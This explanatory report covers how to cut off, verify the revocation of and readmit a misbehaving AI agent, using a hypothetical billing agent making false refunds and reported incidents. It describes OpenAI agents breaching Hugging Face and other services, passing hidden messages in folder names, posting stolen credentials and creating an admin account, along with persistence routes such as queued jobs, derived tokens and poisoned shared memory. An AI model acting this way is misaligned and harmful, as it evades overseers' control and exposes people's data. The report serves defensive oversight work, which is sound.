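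US legislators have concentrated on AI developers. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch was "near impossible to implement today" because people use so many different models and agents. He recommends that companies control their own agents and block outside ones.

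Even if the developer's switch worked, it would leave A's payment token valid and A's scheduled payment in place. The Act would therefore supplement a company's own cut-off procedure but could not replace it.

### Rehearsing the cut-off

The September run shows what can happen when a company relies on an automatic stop that doesn't work as expected. Matthew Rogers, an expert on industrial control systems at CISA, makes the general point in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*: "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work". He adds that a plan can pass small, isolated tests and still fail across the whole system.

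A discussion exercise is the easiest way to start practising a cut-off. In-Q-Tel (2026) offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that has gone wrong. The exercise can reveal that two people each expect the other to order the cut-off, but it can't reveal technical faults, such as the payments service failing to apply its block list.

A technical rehearsal needs a practice agent with its own identity, test accounts and the same kinds of access as A. The practice agent sends one-cent payments between the company's own accounts until the operator orders the cut-off. The team then measures how long after the order each service accepted its last payment. It also checks that the practice agent can't obtain a new token, that the scheduler doesn't restart it and that B is still working.

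Later rehearsals can add faults, such as an issuer that is down, an identity administrator who doesn't answer, or a practice agent that switches to another tool when refused. CISA's officials advise operators of essential services to prepare for losing internet, phone and cloud services. A company that keeps its cut-off instructions online should also keep an offline copy. The team should also practise restoring access, because operators may hesitate to use a control they don't know how to reverse.

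### What should precede readmission

Restoring A's access needs stronger evidence than removing it did. The company can reverse a mistaken hold in minutes, but if it restores access too early, the refunds may start again.

Under the October guidance, the operator rebuilds the agent from verified copies of its model, software and tool settings, and fixes or reports any weakness the agent exploited. The operator then tests that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown controls work, and checks whether the new controls would have caught the original incident. The operator also needs evidence that no access is left over from the old agent. Before the agent resumes, the decision and the remaining risk must be recorded, and senior leadership must be satisfied with that risk.

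One way to replay an incident is for the operator to send A's recorded requests through the new controls in a test system. If the broker has a fixed rule that every refund must match a customer, it will refuse the false refunds every time. This tests the controls but not the repaired agent, which might now make different requests.

To test the agent, the operator has to rerun it many times in the same situation, because AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, as participants in the NIST workshop noted. If A still sent false refunds in one run out of ten, a test of ten runs would show no false refunds about 35 per cent of the time, and a test of thirty runs about 4 per cent of the time.

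Before redeploying an internal model that had taken actions its users did not want, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where this had happened, running the model with a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence about known failures but weaker evidence about new ones, and OpenAI assessed the results itself.

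A repaired agent should get a new identity and new credentials. If the operator instead lifted the suspension on A's old identity, any token blocked only by that suspension would work again, including copies A had left elsewhere. A new identity also keeps the repaired agent's actions separate from its earlier ones in the logs. The operator should not load the old conversation into the repaired agent without checking it, because it may still contain the text that caused the fault.

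Access can return in stages. After its two-week pause in August, OpenAI restarted with smaller-scale training and evaluation and kept its largest planned run on hold. After the September pause, it resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider.

The billing company could start by letting the new agent read accounts and propose refunds, while a person sends each one. If its proposals are sound for two weeks, the agent could send up to $500 a day in refunds itself, and the company could raise the limit later. The old identity should stay blocked permanently, and any attempt to use it should trigger an alarm, because it would reveal a process or a copied credential that the operator had missed.

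## Sub-agents, queued jobs and proof that no access remains

By 01:04 the operator has suspended A's identity, blocked it at the company's services, revoked its payment token and ended its process. The payment that A queued for 02:00 can still go out, because none of these steps changes an order that the payments service has already accepted.

### How the 02:00 payment survives

| Time | What happens |
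|---|---|
| 00:50 | A orders a payment for 02:00. The payments service checks A's token, accepts the order and stores it. |
| 01:03 | The operator blocks A's identity and revokes its token. The service now refuses new orders from A. |
| 01:04 | A's process ends. |
| 02:00 | A worker program at the payments service takes the order from the queue and pays it, using the service's own credentials at the bank. |

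The service needed A's token only at 00:50. After that, A's name is only a field in the stored order, so the block list stops the payment only if the worker checks the list when the payment falls due.

That check has to come late enough, because a worker that checks the list at 01:59 and sends the payment to the bank at 02:00 will miss a block added in between. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "effect frontier" for the last point at which an effect can still be prevented. For this payment, that is probably when the bank accepts the instruction.

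### What else can carry A's authority

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can hold, pass on or use authority after the agent that obtained that authority is gone. Carriers also cause problems in ordinary work. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can continue after its parent has changed its plan, and that a queued message can outlast the approval for it.

The last column of the table adapts the evidence that Zhu and Wang require from different kinds of service.

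| Carrier | How it can act after A has gone | Evidence that it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | It runs as a separate process with its own credentials | Its final status or a service's refusal, and the same for any agents it started |
| Derived token | A used its own token to obtain another, which may survive when the first is revoked | The issuer's record for every derived token, and a limit on how long services take to apply a revocation |
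| Queued job | A worker on another machine picks it up | A fence on the queue, a record of messages with no gaps, and a final result for each accepted message |
| Scheduled task | A timer keeps creating new jobs | A disabled timer, and a final result for each job it has already created |
| Callback | An outside service contacts a program that A registered, and that program acts | A cancelled registration, and a final result for each call already made |
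| Accepted operation | The service completes it without consulting A | A final result, or a record that the service refused it at the last step |

Scheduled tasks are easy to miss. If A had set up a nightly refund job, the queue could be empty at 01:05 and contain a new refund the following night.

### Two wrong ways to treat sub-agents

A delegation graph shows each agent as a point and each delegation as an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. It starts from a root, a person or system whose authority nobody in the graph has to grant. In the billing example, the finance manager is the root:

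- The finance manager authorizes A and B.
- A authorizes its two sub-agents, C and D. C matches customers' payments to invoices, and D prepares refunds.
- B also authorizes C, because it needs the matched invoices to close the accounts.
- D has delegated some work to E, an agent at an outside company that prints and posts refund cheques.

The operator could delete everything below A. This would stop C, D and E, but B could no longer close the accounts, even though it authorized C independently. This mistake is called over-revocation.

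If the operator instead leaves C alone because B needs it, C may still hold a token from A or a list of refunds that A asked it to send. C would then keep acting on A's authority after the cut-off while appearing to work for B.

Organisational boundaries cause another problem, under-revocation. If the operator deletes only the agents in the company's own register, D loses its access but E can keep posting cheques.

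### Keeping access only through another valid path

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its access only if at least one valid path still connects it to a root. Let *G* be the delegation graph, *e* the withdrawn delegation and reach(*G*) the set of agents that a root can reach by following the arrows. The agents that should lose access are:

*T* = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

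Before the cut-off, the finance manager can reach A, B, C, D and E. Without the delegation to A, the manager can reach only B and C, so A, D and E lose their access. C keeps its access through B.

The calculation takes two passes through the graph. For graphs of 2,000 agents, it took about two milliseconds, but checking the digital signatures on the evidence took nearly half a second.

When several delegations end at once, the software should remove all of them before calculating who has lost access. Suppose the operator discovers that B is also misbehaving and withdraws both A's and B's delegations to C. If the software evaluates each withdrawal separately, it counts the other delegation as still valid each time, and C keeps its access even though neither delegation remains.

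Liu and colleagues tested this on random graphs, withdrawing two to four delegations at a time from agents that had several. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases. This matters for incident response, when operators are most likely to withdraw many delegations together.

An outside company also needs to be able to check the result without access to the whole graph. In the proposed system, the organisation behind each delegating agent signs the delegation, and the organisation behind the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted. Without that list, somebody could make agent C appear cut off by hiding agent B's delegation to it.

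The main test used LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan examined. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. The researchers then selected 320 withdrawals that left the affected agent with another source of authority. In all 320 cases, the path rule kept the agent's access, while deleting everything below the withdrawn delegation removed it.

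They also compared the methods over 1,960 withdrawals. Deleting everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right result in 35.7 per cent of cases, and deleting only within one organisation did so in 49 per cent. The second method missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary.

The researchers used the path rule itself to define the right answer, so its perfect score shows only that the software applies the rule correctly. The test also shows that simpler methods often differ from the rule. It doesn't show how often shared agents occur in practice, because the researchers designed the workflows. They also examined 47 workflow graphs extracted from 28 outside applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a step with more than one parent.

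The rule applies only where any one path is enough. If a large refund needs authority from both A and B, losing either should stop the refund. The system also doesn't solve the problem of notifying others of a withdrawal, so an outside company that hasn't been notified will keep accepting E's requests.

### Giving a shared worker a fresh authorization

The path through B allows C to keep working, but it does not determine which of C's current jobs may continue. Zhu and Wang therefore record both the authorizations that could support a job and the one it is using.

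Suppose C starts an invoice-matching job under A's authorization, though B's could also support it. When the operator retires A's authority, the job cannot automatically continue under B's. The system must make a new decision under B's current authorization and switch the job to that authorization in a single step. The switch cannot change the job or widen its permitted effects, and it produces a single-use receipt.

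The system must end the refunds on C's list from A. It cannot switch them to B's authorization, because B never authorized refunds. It must also end any job that needs authorization from both A and B, because B's alone was never sufficient. Changing a job's label from "A" to "B" has no effect, because the services check the recorded authorization.

### How far a revocation should reach

How to treat sub-agents also depends on why the parent is losing its access. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues) gives the example of an employee who moves to another position. The permissions this employee gave to colleagues should usually remain, but if the employee abused their rights, it makes sense to delete those permissions too.

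Database systems had already implemented several such methods when Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified them by three choices.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the direct recipient loses access | Global: the loss also reaches those the recipient authorized |
| Dominance | Weak: permissions from other grantors remain | Strong: the revoker also overrides grantors whose own rights depend on the revoker |
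| Resilience | Delete: somebody else can grant the permission again | Negative: a standing denial overrides new grants until somebody lifts it |

The three choices give eight possible methods. The path rule is global because it extends to D and E, and weak because it leaves B's separate grant to C in place. The operator should also add a standing denial for A. Otherwise B could pass some of its authority to A a minute later, perhaps because A had asked for help with an unfinished task.

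Standing denials are harder to define correctly than they look. Cramer and colleagues found that the 2001 definition could give an agent access even when every chain of delegation to it included someone who had denied it access.

For example, suppose C authorizes another agent, F, and A and B both deny F access. Under the 2001 definition, A's denial doesn't cancel C's grant, because C also has authority through B. Likewise, B's denial doesn't cancel it, because C also has authority through A. F therefore gets access, although every route to F passes through A or B. As with simultaneous withdrawals, the error comes from considering each denial separately.

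A safer definition avoids this, but Cramer and colleagues prove that checking access under it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case as the graph grows. The problem becomes manageable if delegation chains have a maximum length, or if everyone must form a tree with one superior each. Limiting chain length is more practical for agents, since a tree would rule out shared workers like C.

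### A protocol for proving that access has ended

Once the operator has decided who should lose access, Zhu and Wang's protocol establishes whether they have lost it. Its actions overlap with the operator's steps at 01:03, but it also creates the records needed to prove the result:

1. Retire the authority at a recorded point. A central ledger gives each grant of authority a version number. At 01:03:00 it permanently retires version 1 of A's authority. The same entry fixes the list of services and message routes to check, and the list of messages already sent under version 1.
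2. Stop new grants. From that point, the issuer refuses to create, pass on, reactivate or widen any authority under version 1. Existing work can still act until the next step reaches it.
3. Fence each service. Every service on the list starts refusing requests under version 1. It records the fence in its own log, so each request falls clearly before or after it.
4. Account for every message in transit. Each message has a unique number and must reach one of three ends: a service on the list accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires under an enforced deadline.
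5. Report the outcome. Each service signs a report of its fence, its open work and its messages. A verifying program combines the reports and decides whether the authority has ended, has not ended, or cannot be determined to have ended.

Services cannot all install their fences at 01:03:00. Suppose the payments service accepts a refund from A at 01:03:02 and installs its fence at 01:03:04. The protocol allows this, but the service must issue a receipt that identifies the refund and the authority behind it. The receipt must also show that the refund comes before the fence in the service's log and cannot lead to any further payment. The services' clocks don't need to agree, because each service compares events only within its own log.

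If there is any known problem, the result is "not ended", even if other evidence is missing. If there is no known problem but some evidence is missing or contradictory, the result is "cannot be determined". Neither result changes to "ended" just because a deadline passes or an agent reports that it has stopped.

| Time | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | The payments service still holds the 02:00 order, and E's company has not replied | Not ended |
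| 01:15 | The payments service has deleted the order and issued a receipt, but E's company has still not replied | Cannot be determined |
| 09:30 | E's company has fenced E and accounted for every cheque, and all other reports are complete | Ended |

"Ended" means that version 1 of A's authority can no longer have any effect at the listed services. Agents B and C may still be running, and past effects, such as refunds paid before the fence, remain in place.

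### Why two empty queues are not enough

An operator might try a simpler test and ask each service whether it has any of A's work left. This can fail even if every service answers truthfully:

1. At 01:05:00 the refund service sends its last message to the payments service.
2. At 01:05:01 the refund service reports that its outgoing queue is empty.
3. At 01:05:02 the payments service reports that its incoming queue is empty.
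4. At 01:05:03 the message arrives, and the payments service makes the refund.

Both reports are true, but the message was in transit between the services when each one checked. Zhu and Wang prove that reports about local work alone cannot distinguish this unsafe case from a safe one. The services could give exactly the same two reports if a fence were about to refuse the message.

Checking the queues again later helps only if there is a limit on how long a message can take. The protocol instead matches messages by number. If the refund service reports that it sent message 42, the verifying program cannot return "ended" until the payments service reports what happened to that message.

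Comparing the number of messages sent and received would not be enough to show that none are still in transit. Suppose the refund service sends messages 41 and 42, and the payments service receives message 41 twice because the network duplicated it. Each service counts two messages, but message 42 has not arrived.

In 1980 Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method for detecting when a computation spread over several machines has finished, with no messages still in transit. Confirming that an agent has been cut off requires a different test, because another agent's work may continue on the same machines, and a scheduled task may restart the first agent's work after every machine has become idle.

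### Real services that report completion too early

Santos-Grueiro found related failures in NATS and Kafka, two systems that carry messages between programs. NATS can report that it has no stored or pending messages while a program that has already received one can still publish another in response, so an empty NATS queue doesn't prove that the work started by its messages has finished.

Santos-Grueiro withdrew a write permission in Kafka and waited until every server in the group had applied the change. The servers correctly stopped authorizing new requests. However, a request that Kafka had authorized earlier, and that the test had paused before it could write, still added its message afterwards because Kafka didn't check its permission again.

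The operator therefore needs to find out whether a service has stopped accepting new requests from A and whether the requests it accepted earlier can still do harm. Not all work has to stop, because a remaining job is harmless if it can have only effects that the company still allows.

For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that blocks new use of the withdrawn permission and waits for earlier requests to finish before reporting that the withdrawal is complete. In a test deployment, the gate closed the gap without blocking unrelated requests. The test covered only one kind of write on a fixed group of servers. The wider study examined six routes through four systems, chosen for their variety, so it doesn't show how common these failures are.

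### What the protocol's tests cover

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on 17 cases and got the expected outcome in all of them. Besides the late effects described earlier, the cases included a restart after the fence was in place and a second process that had loaded its information before the cut-off. The fence blocked the late effect both times. The result was "cannot be determined" in two cases with missing evidence and "not ended" in two with known unfinished work.

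A separate checking program, which shared no code with the first, examined the records and agreed on all 17 cases. The researchers then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by making a message appear to have been sent after the cut-off. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time, so the altered files still looked intact. The checker rejected all 44 because the recorded events broke the protocol's rules.

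This is good evidence that the program follows its own rules in the situations the researchers anticipated, but it is little evidence of how often a real cut-off would succeed. The researchers chose each of the 17 cases to test a particular rule, so the cases were not a random sample of real incidents. Even if they had been, 17 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

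Because the suite used no real provider, it also didn't test whether a commercial payments service can install a fence in time or supply the required receipts. The same researchers designed both programs, so a mistaken assumption could appear in both.

Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol never wrongly returns "ended", provided certain assumptions hold. One is that the list fixed in the first step covers every route by which the authority can have an effect. If A had registered a callback at an unlisted service, every listed service could report correctly and the result would still be wrong.

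### Requests whose outcome is unknown

Suppose that at 00:59, before the false refunds began, A sent the payments service a genuine $200 refund for a customer and received no reply. The service may have paid the refund, refused it or not yet received it. If another agent sends it again, the customer may receive $400, but if nobody does, the customer may receive nothing.

Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a reference number that identifies repeated requests as the same one. If A sent the refund with key 501, repeating the identical request with that key returns the original result without paying twice. But if a replacement agent creates a new refund with key 502, the service treats it as a separate payment.

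Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, describe a system that keeps the original request and any replacement under one reservation. After a lost reply, it follows these rules:

1. Keep the $200 charged against the spending limit, and don't issue a replacement.
2. Ask the service for the final result. If the refund went through, record it and finish.
3. If there is evidence that the refund did not happen, make the service refuse the original request should it arrive late.
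4. Only then release the $200 or allow one replacement.

The third rule is necessary because "no such refund" may be true at 01:05 and false at 01:06. Without the refusal, the delayed original refund and its replacement could both go through.

If the operator revokes A's authority before the system has recorded the refund as submitted, the system does not send the request. If the operator revokes it later, the request may still take effect, and somebody has to find out whether it did. For a false refund, the operator would follow the first three rules but never issue a replacement.

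Tong and colleagues tested the approach with Stripe, a payment company, and Resend, an email service. All 210 trials of Stripe's behaviour gave the results they had predicted. No duplicate effect occurred in 40 tests that closed one request before issuing another, 30 in which a payment's confirmation and cancellation overlapped, or 10 of crash recovery with Stripe. Unlike Zhu and Wang's tests, these used real outside services, but they covered only two providers and the failures the researchers had planned.

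When a service cannot return a reliable result for a repeated request, the system leaves the outcome uncertain, keeps the money charged and blocks automatic retries. A customer who is owed a refund may then have to wait until a person has checked the bank statement.

### Limits that several agents share

A shared spending limit can fail if each agent's requests are checked separately. Suppose agents A and D share a refund limit of $1,000 and have already refunded $900. Both request a $100 refund at the same moment, through different servers. Each server reads the total as $900 and approves the request, so the agents refund $1,100 in total even though each server applied the limit correctly to the total it read.

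Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and past actions across a session and rejects forbidden combinations. Its guarantee holds only if the system decides on requests one at a time. For refunds, the company therefore needs a single record of the total, and each check must add the new amount to it before the next check begins. This adds a small delay and makes all refunds depend on that record being available.

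The company could instead give A and D $500 each to spend without consulting a shared record. However, D might run out while A still had money. Each new sub-agent's share must also come out of the existing $1,000.

When the operator cuts off A and D, the company must keep money reserved for anything that may still go through, as with A's own budget. This includes the 02:00 payment until the payments service confirms that it has deleted the order.

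It also includes any cheques E could still issue. If E has permission to issue $300 in cheques and its company hasn't confirmed that E is fenced off, giving that $300 to a replacement agent would let both agents spend the same money.

### Services that cannot be certified

Some services give the operator no way to check or block requests. Suppose E's company accepts cheque orders through a web address that replies only "received". The operator cannot look up an order, block E or obtain a receipt, and orders never expire. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody outside such a service can reliably certify that it is closed.

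The proof compares two situations in which everything the operator can observe today is the same. In one, E's company has no orders left. In the other, it has one delayed order that will produce a cheque next week. Any test that relies on those observations, however sophisticated, must give the same result in both, so if it returns "ended" in the first situation, it is wrong in the second. A test that never returns "ended" avoids this error but can't recognise the first situation.

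One additional feature may be enough to change this. If the company reliably cancelled any order not printed within 24 hours, the operator could fence new orders from D and wait for the last order's deadline to pass. If the company instead offered a reliable status query, the operator could look for open orders but would still need the fence to keep new ones from arriving.

The operator should check these features on the interface the agents use. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of merging a code change on GitHub after a review. GitHub's own interface can block the merge if the code has changed since the reviewer approved it. The Model Context Protocol tool that the study tested lacked this option, and in a controlled run it merged a version other than the one approved. A program limited to that tool cannot guarantee that the approved version is the one merged.

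If E's company cannot add a control, the company may be able to block the effect at a later step. For example, its bank could stop payment on every cheque E might have issued. This keeps the money in the account, but E's company may still print and post the cheques. The operator can then certify that the bank account is closed to E, while the outcome for E's company remains "cannot be determined".

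## Data and secrets the agent has already read

Ending an agent's authority does not undo what it has already read, even if every service certifies that the authority has ended, and nobody can recall information that has reached a recipient. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access to a data source can block future reads, but information the workflow has already stored needs separate controls on its use and release.

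Suppose that before 01:03 A had saved a spreadsheet of 400 customer records, opened a configuration file containing a database password, and written "Refunds do not need a matching customer account" in a memory it shares with B and C. Its sub-agent D had sent E's company the names and addresses of customers who were due cheques.

| What remains | What the operator can do | What the operator cannot do |
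|---|---|---|
| Copies, such as the spreadsheet | Search for them and delete them | Prove that the search found every copy |
| Secrets, such as the password | Replace them, so that the old ones stop working | Undo anything somebody read with them before that |
| Notes that other agents read | Delete them, or filter them out at every read | Undo what other agents have already decided from them |
| Information sent out, such as the addresses | Notify the people affected and ask the recipient to delete it | Make the recipient forget it |

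### Copies the agent made

The customer database's log lists the records A read, and the file store's log lists the files A wrote. The operator should also search places where data collects unintentionally, such as temporary files and the conversation log that the software around A keeps.

Searching the contents of text files for exact text misses copies that are in another form or stored elsewhere. During the July breach, according to OpenAI, agents passed messages to one another in folder names. One run received data from a Hugging Face server as an image and decoded it.

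Copies may also exist outside the company. Engadget's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents used four accounts on four outside services. They used one account to store data and another as a relay. An operator can search accounts like these only with help from the account's owner or the service.

Investigating the incident creates more copies of the data and secrets, including the saved contents of A's memory. Hugging Face analysed its attack log with a model on its own machines after commercial providers' safeguards blocked the material. It reports that this kept all the credentials mentioned in the log within its systems. The billing company could also limit exposure by keeping one restricted copy as evidence and setting a date for deleting it.

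### Why an exposed password must be replaced

The agent may be wrong when it tells the operator that it kept no copy of the password, even if it is being honest. The password was in the text the model works from, so it may also be in the conversation log, a compressed summary or the instructions the agent gave its sub-agents. A search that finds no copies doesn't prove there are none. Replacing the password makes every copy of the old one useless, including any that the search missed.

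Secrets can also spread quickly between agents. OpenAI reports that on 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the shared message board, where agents in later evaluations could read them. Stopping the first agent would not have removed the credentials from the board. Hugging Face began replacing credentials beyond those it knew were affected, as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

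In the billing case, the password belongs to a reporting account that B, C and a nightly statement program also use. Blocking A's identity at 01:03 had no effect on this account, because the database treats anyone with the password as the reporting account. The operator could replace the password in two ways:

- Change it immediately, at 01:05. Any copy A made stops working, but B, C and the statement program also lose access until each has the new password.
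- Create a second account, move the legitimate users to it and disable the old account at 01:35. Nobody's work stops, but a copied password works for another 30 minutes. At 100 records a second, that is long enough to read 180,000 records.

For monthly accounts, changing the password immediately is better because B can wait. If a hospital ward depended on the account, the operator might instead let the old and new passwords overlap, accepting the old one only from known machines.

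Either method can break a program that nobody remembered, such as one that runs once a quarter. Checking the account's login history before the change helps find such programs. Afterwards, any attempt to use the old password should trigger an alarm, as with A's old identity.

The operator must also close any connections still open under the old password and remove anything created with it. OpenAI removed the shared repository credential from new research workloads, but that alone would not have removed a user account its agents had created after using the credential to gain administrator rights.

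This time the operator should give B, C and the statement program separate accounts, and should not put the new passwords in a file that an agent can open. A broker can keep the passwords out of the agents' reach altogether.

### Notes in a shared memory

Many agents have a persistent memory, a store of facts from earlier work that the surrounding software searches when a new question comes up. Many memory systems use soft revocation, marking an outdated fact as invalid but keeping it so that people can later check what was true at the time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether the mark keeps agents from acting on the fact.

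Researchers loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement in nine scenarios. In one scenario, the withdrawn policy allowed sending personal data to outside vendors and the replacement prohibited it. An agent received whatever the memory system returned for an ordinary question, then chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models.

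None of the five systems enforced the withdrawal in every case, and they failed in three ways:

- Cognee, langmem and mem0 never recorded the withdrawal when they had to work it out from ordinary text.
- Zep recorded some withdrawals but did not show them to the application, so the application could not filter out the old policy.
- Graphiti recorded the withdrawal and showed it, but by default still returned the old policy. Mem0 did the same when the researchers switched off its standard filter.

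The researchers could measure the full effect of only the last of these failures. Both systems returned the withdrawn policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1 per cent). The rate ranged from 15 per cent for Grok-4-Fast to 60 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and more capable models were not consistently safer. The models received both policies as plain text, with nothing to show which was current.

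Filtering out the marked policies before the agent read them reduced the rate to zero, while an instruction to disregard superseded facts reduced it only to 37.2 per cent.

The 43.1 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and one of the two systems was not running on its normal settings. The rate was 81 per cent in scenarios where the agent's instructions did not forbid the unsafe action and 12.9 per cent where they did, though the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways.

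### When a second agent reads the first one's decision

Shen and colleagues then gave decoy tools to agents on Graphiti. The tools recorded each attempted action without carrying it out. In 62 of 360 runs, the first agent used a dangerous tool and recorded its decision in the shared memory. A second agent then received an ordinary question about the same work, and it repeated the unsafe decision in 42 of the 62 runs. With a filter on what it read, the second agent did so in 13.

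The filter removes the withdrawn policy but misses the first agent's record of its decision, because that record is a new entry that nobody has marked. Memory systems differ in how often they keep such records. In a related test, Graphiti's usual process for adding text kept only 12 per cent of them. When the application wrote the records directly into Graphiti, it kept them all, and later agents acted unsafely in 72 to 83 per cent of runs despite the filter.

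Asking another agent to review the decision didn't help much, because the reviewer searched the same memory. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer independently chose it too. When the filter covered every agent from the start, no agent chose the unsafe action. So if the billing company asked B to check A's work, B would need the payments service's records as well as the shared memory.

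### A guard for withdrawn records

Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks records as they pass from the memory to the agent. It withholds any record marked as withdrawn in the memory. It then looks for pairs of records that contradict each other on the same subject, for example by giving different quantities, and withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it passes on both and reports the conflict. An earlier version relied on the order of the search results to decide which was older. On a memory with no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the withdrawn one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 100 per cent.

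Where the memory's marks were visible, both the guard and the simple filter prevented every unsafe action. This is weak evidence for the guard's design, since both read the same marks. The contradiction check helped when mem0 had missed the withdrawal. The simple filter alone allowed 5 unsafe actions in 810 trials with mem0's normal settings and 24 with mem0's standard filter off, while the guard allowed none.

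On Zep, the guard missed 10 of 14 withdrawn records because Zep splits a policy into several records and marks only some of them as withdrawn. Unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. When the systems had to detect withdrawals from ordinary text, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records across all systems, so an agent could miss a rule that still applies.

The guard could make A's note more harmful. Suppose the shared memory also contains the company's real rule, that every refund needs a matching customer account. The rule is older than A's note and contradicts it, so the guard could withhold the rule and give B the note.

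The operator should instead select notes by author and date. After saving a copy for investigators, the operator can remove everything A wrote since it was last known to be working properly. Notes that B and C wrote after reading A's are harder to find because they carry B's and C's names. The operator can trace them only if the memory system recorded which notes each agent read.

### Information already sent out

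E's company can delete the customers' names and addresses and confirm the deletion, but the billing company cannot verify it. Notifying the people affected lets them take steps that the operator can't, such as changing their passwords or watching for fraud.

A notice should explain what the agent read, how and when, and what remains unknown. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, quoted by Information Age, described how the agent got in and offered supporting evidence. It also said a review had found no evidence of access to patients' records. That is a weaker claim than saying the agent read none, and how much assurance it gives depends on how completely the agent's activity was recorded.

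The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

Hugging Face published its notice before it had finished checking whether customer data was affected, and promised to contact any affected customers. An early, incomplete notice may worry people whose data is safe, but it is better than a later one if a password or token might be exposed, because the secret keeps working until its owner replaces it.

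### Limiting how much an agent reads

Since nobody can undo an agent's reading of data, the most reliable protection is to give it less to read. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report. One processes a set of approved records locally, and the other sends a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, even though the agent could do the task without them, so the company should compare plans before deciding which permissions to grant.

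A needs invoice numbers, amounts and account details to issue refunds, but not dates of birth. The database can leave out the columns A doesn't need and limit how many records it can read. If A usually reads 400 records a night, a nightly limit of 500 would cap how many it could read on a night when it misbehaved.

The limit would also stop A's work on an unusually busy night, and an agent may not know which data it needs until it has looked at some. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first, then requiring separate approval for anything more. Reading 500 records could still expose 500 customers, and an agent could collect more each night. A's sub-agents must share the limit, as they would a spending limit.

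### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to data at its source and copies the label to anything made from that data. If A summarises ten customer records, the summary gets the label "customer data", and the email tool blocks it from leaving the company. After A's access is cut off, labels could also show which files and notes came from data that A had read.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that software cannot yet work out which of a language model's inputs contributed to its output, so it has to assume that all of them did. Once A has read a customer record, even its message about public exchange rates is labelled as customer data. This spread of labels to harmless material, known as label creep, can block legitimate work.

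In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents, without a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced this share. Connecting agents directly also reduced it, because the data then didn't pass through other agents and leave its label on them.

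However, each connection between agents also needs monitoring. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. No arrangement completely prevented label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

*Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs affected an output and keeps only their labels. On a benchmark of attacks that use planted instructions, it removed the most unnecessary labels of the eight methods compared, though its lead over one of them was not statistically significant. It kept the labels on almost all data flows involved in attacks, but any label it removes by mistake could let protected data out.

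*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes graded labels, which would record how much information each input contributed. It also suggests asking a person to approve some releases, which would slow the work down.

Labels also have to stay with data when it changes form. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests tracking methods on data that agents have reworded over several steps, data that influences a decision without appearing in the output, and data that resurfaces in a later session or with another agent, as in A's note to B.

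Labels can still work when a check outside the model enforces them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that labels sensitive records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share data. In the paper's tests, between 0 and 3.3 per cent of protected items leaked, depending on the attack and benchmark. Agents using it completed 72.4 per cent of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent under the best of the other defences.

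In these tests, an outsider tried to talk the agent into revealing data. The tests assumed that the agent was trustworthy and its tools worked correctly, and they excluded planted instructions that take over the agent, so they provide little evidence about a hijacked or deceptive agent. The system also relies on a separate model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record.

### Limits on outbound traffic

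An outbound limit blocks all of an agent's network connections except those to approved addresses. NVIDIA recommends one at every network boundary an agent touches. Where companies enforced such limits, NVIDIA's red team had to work entirely through the agent, which made attacks slower and less reliable.

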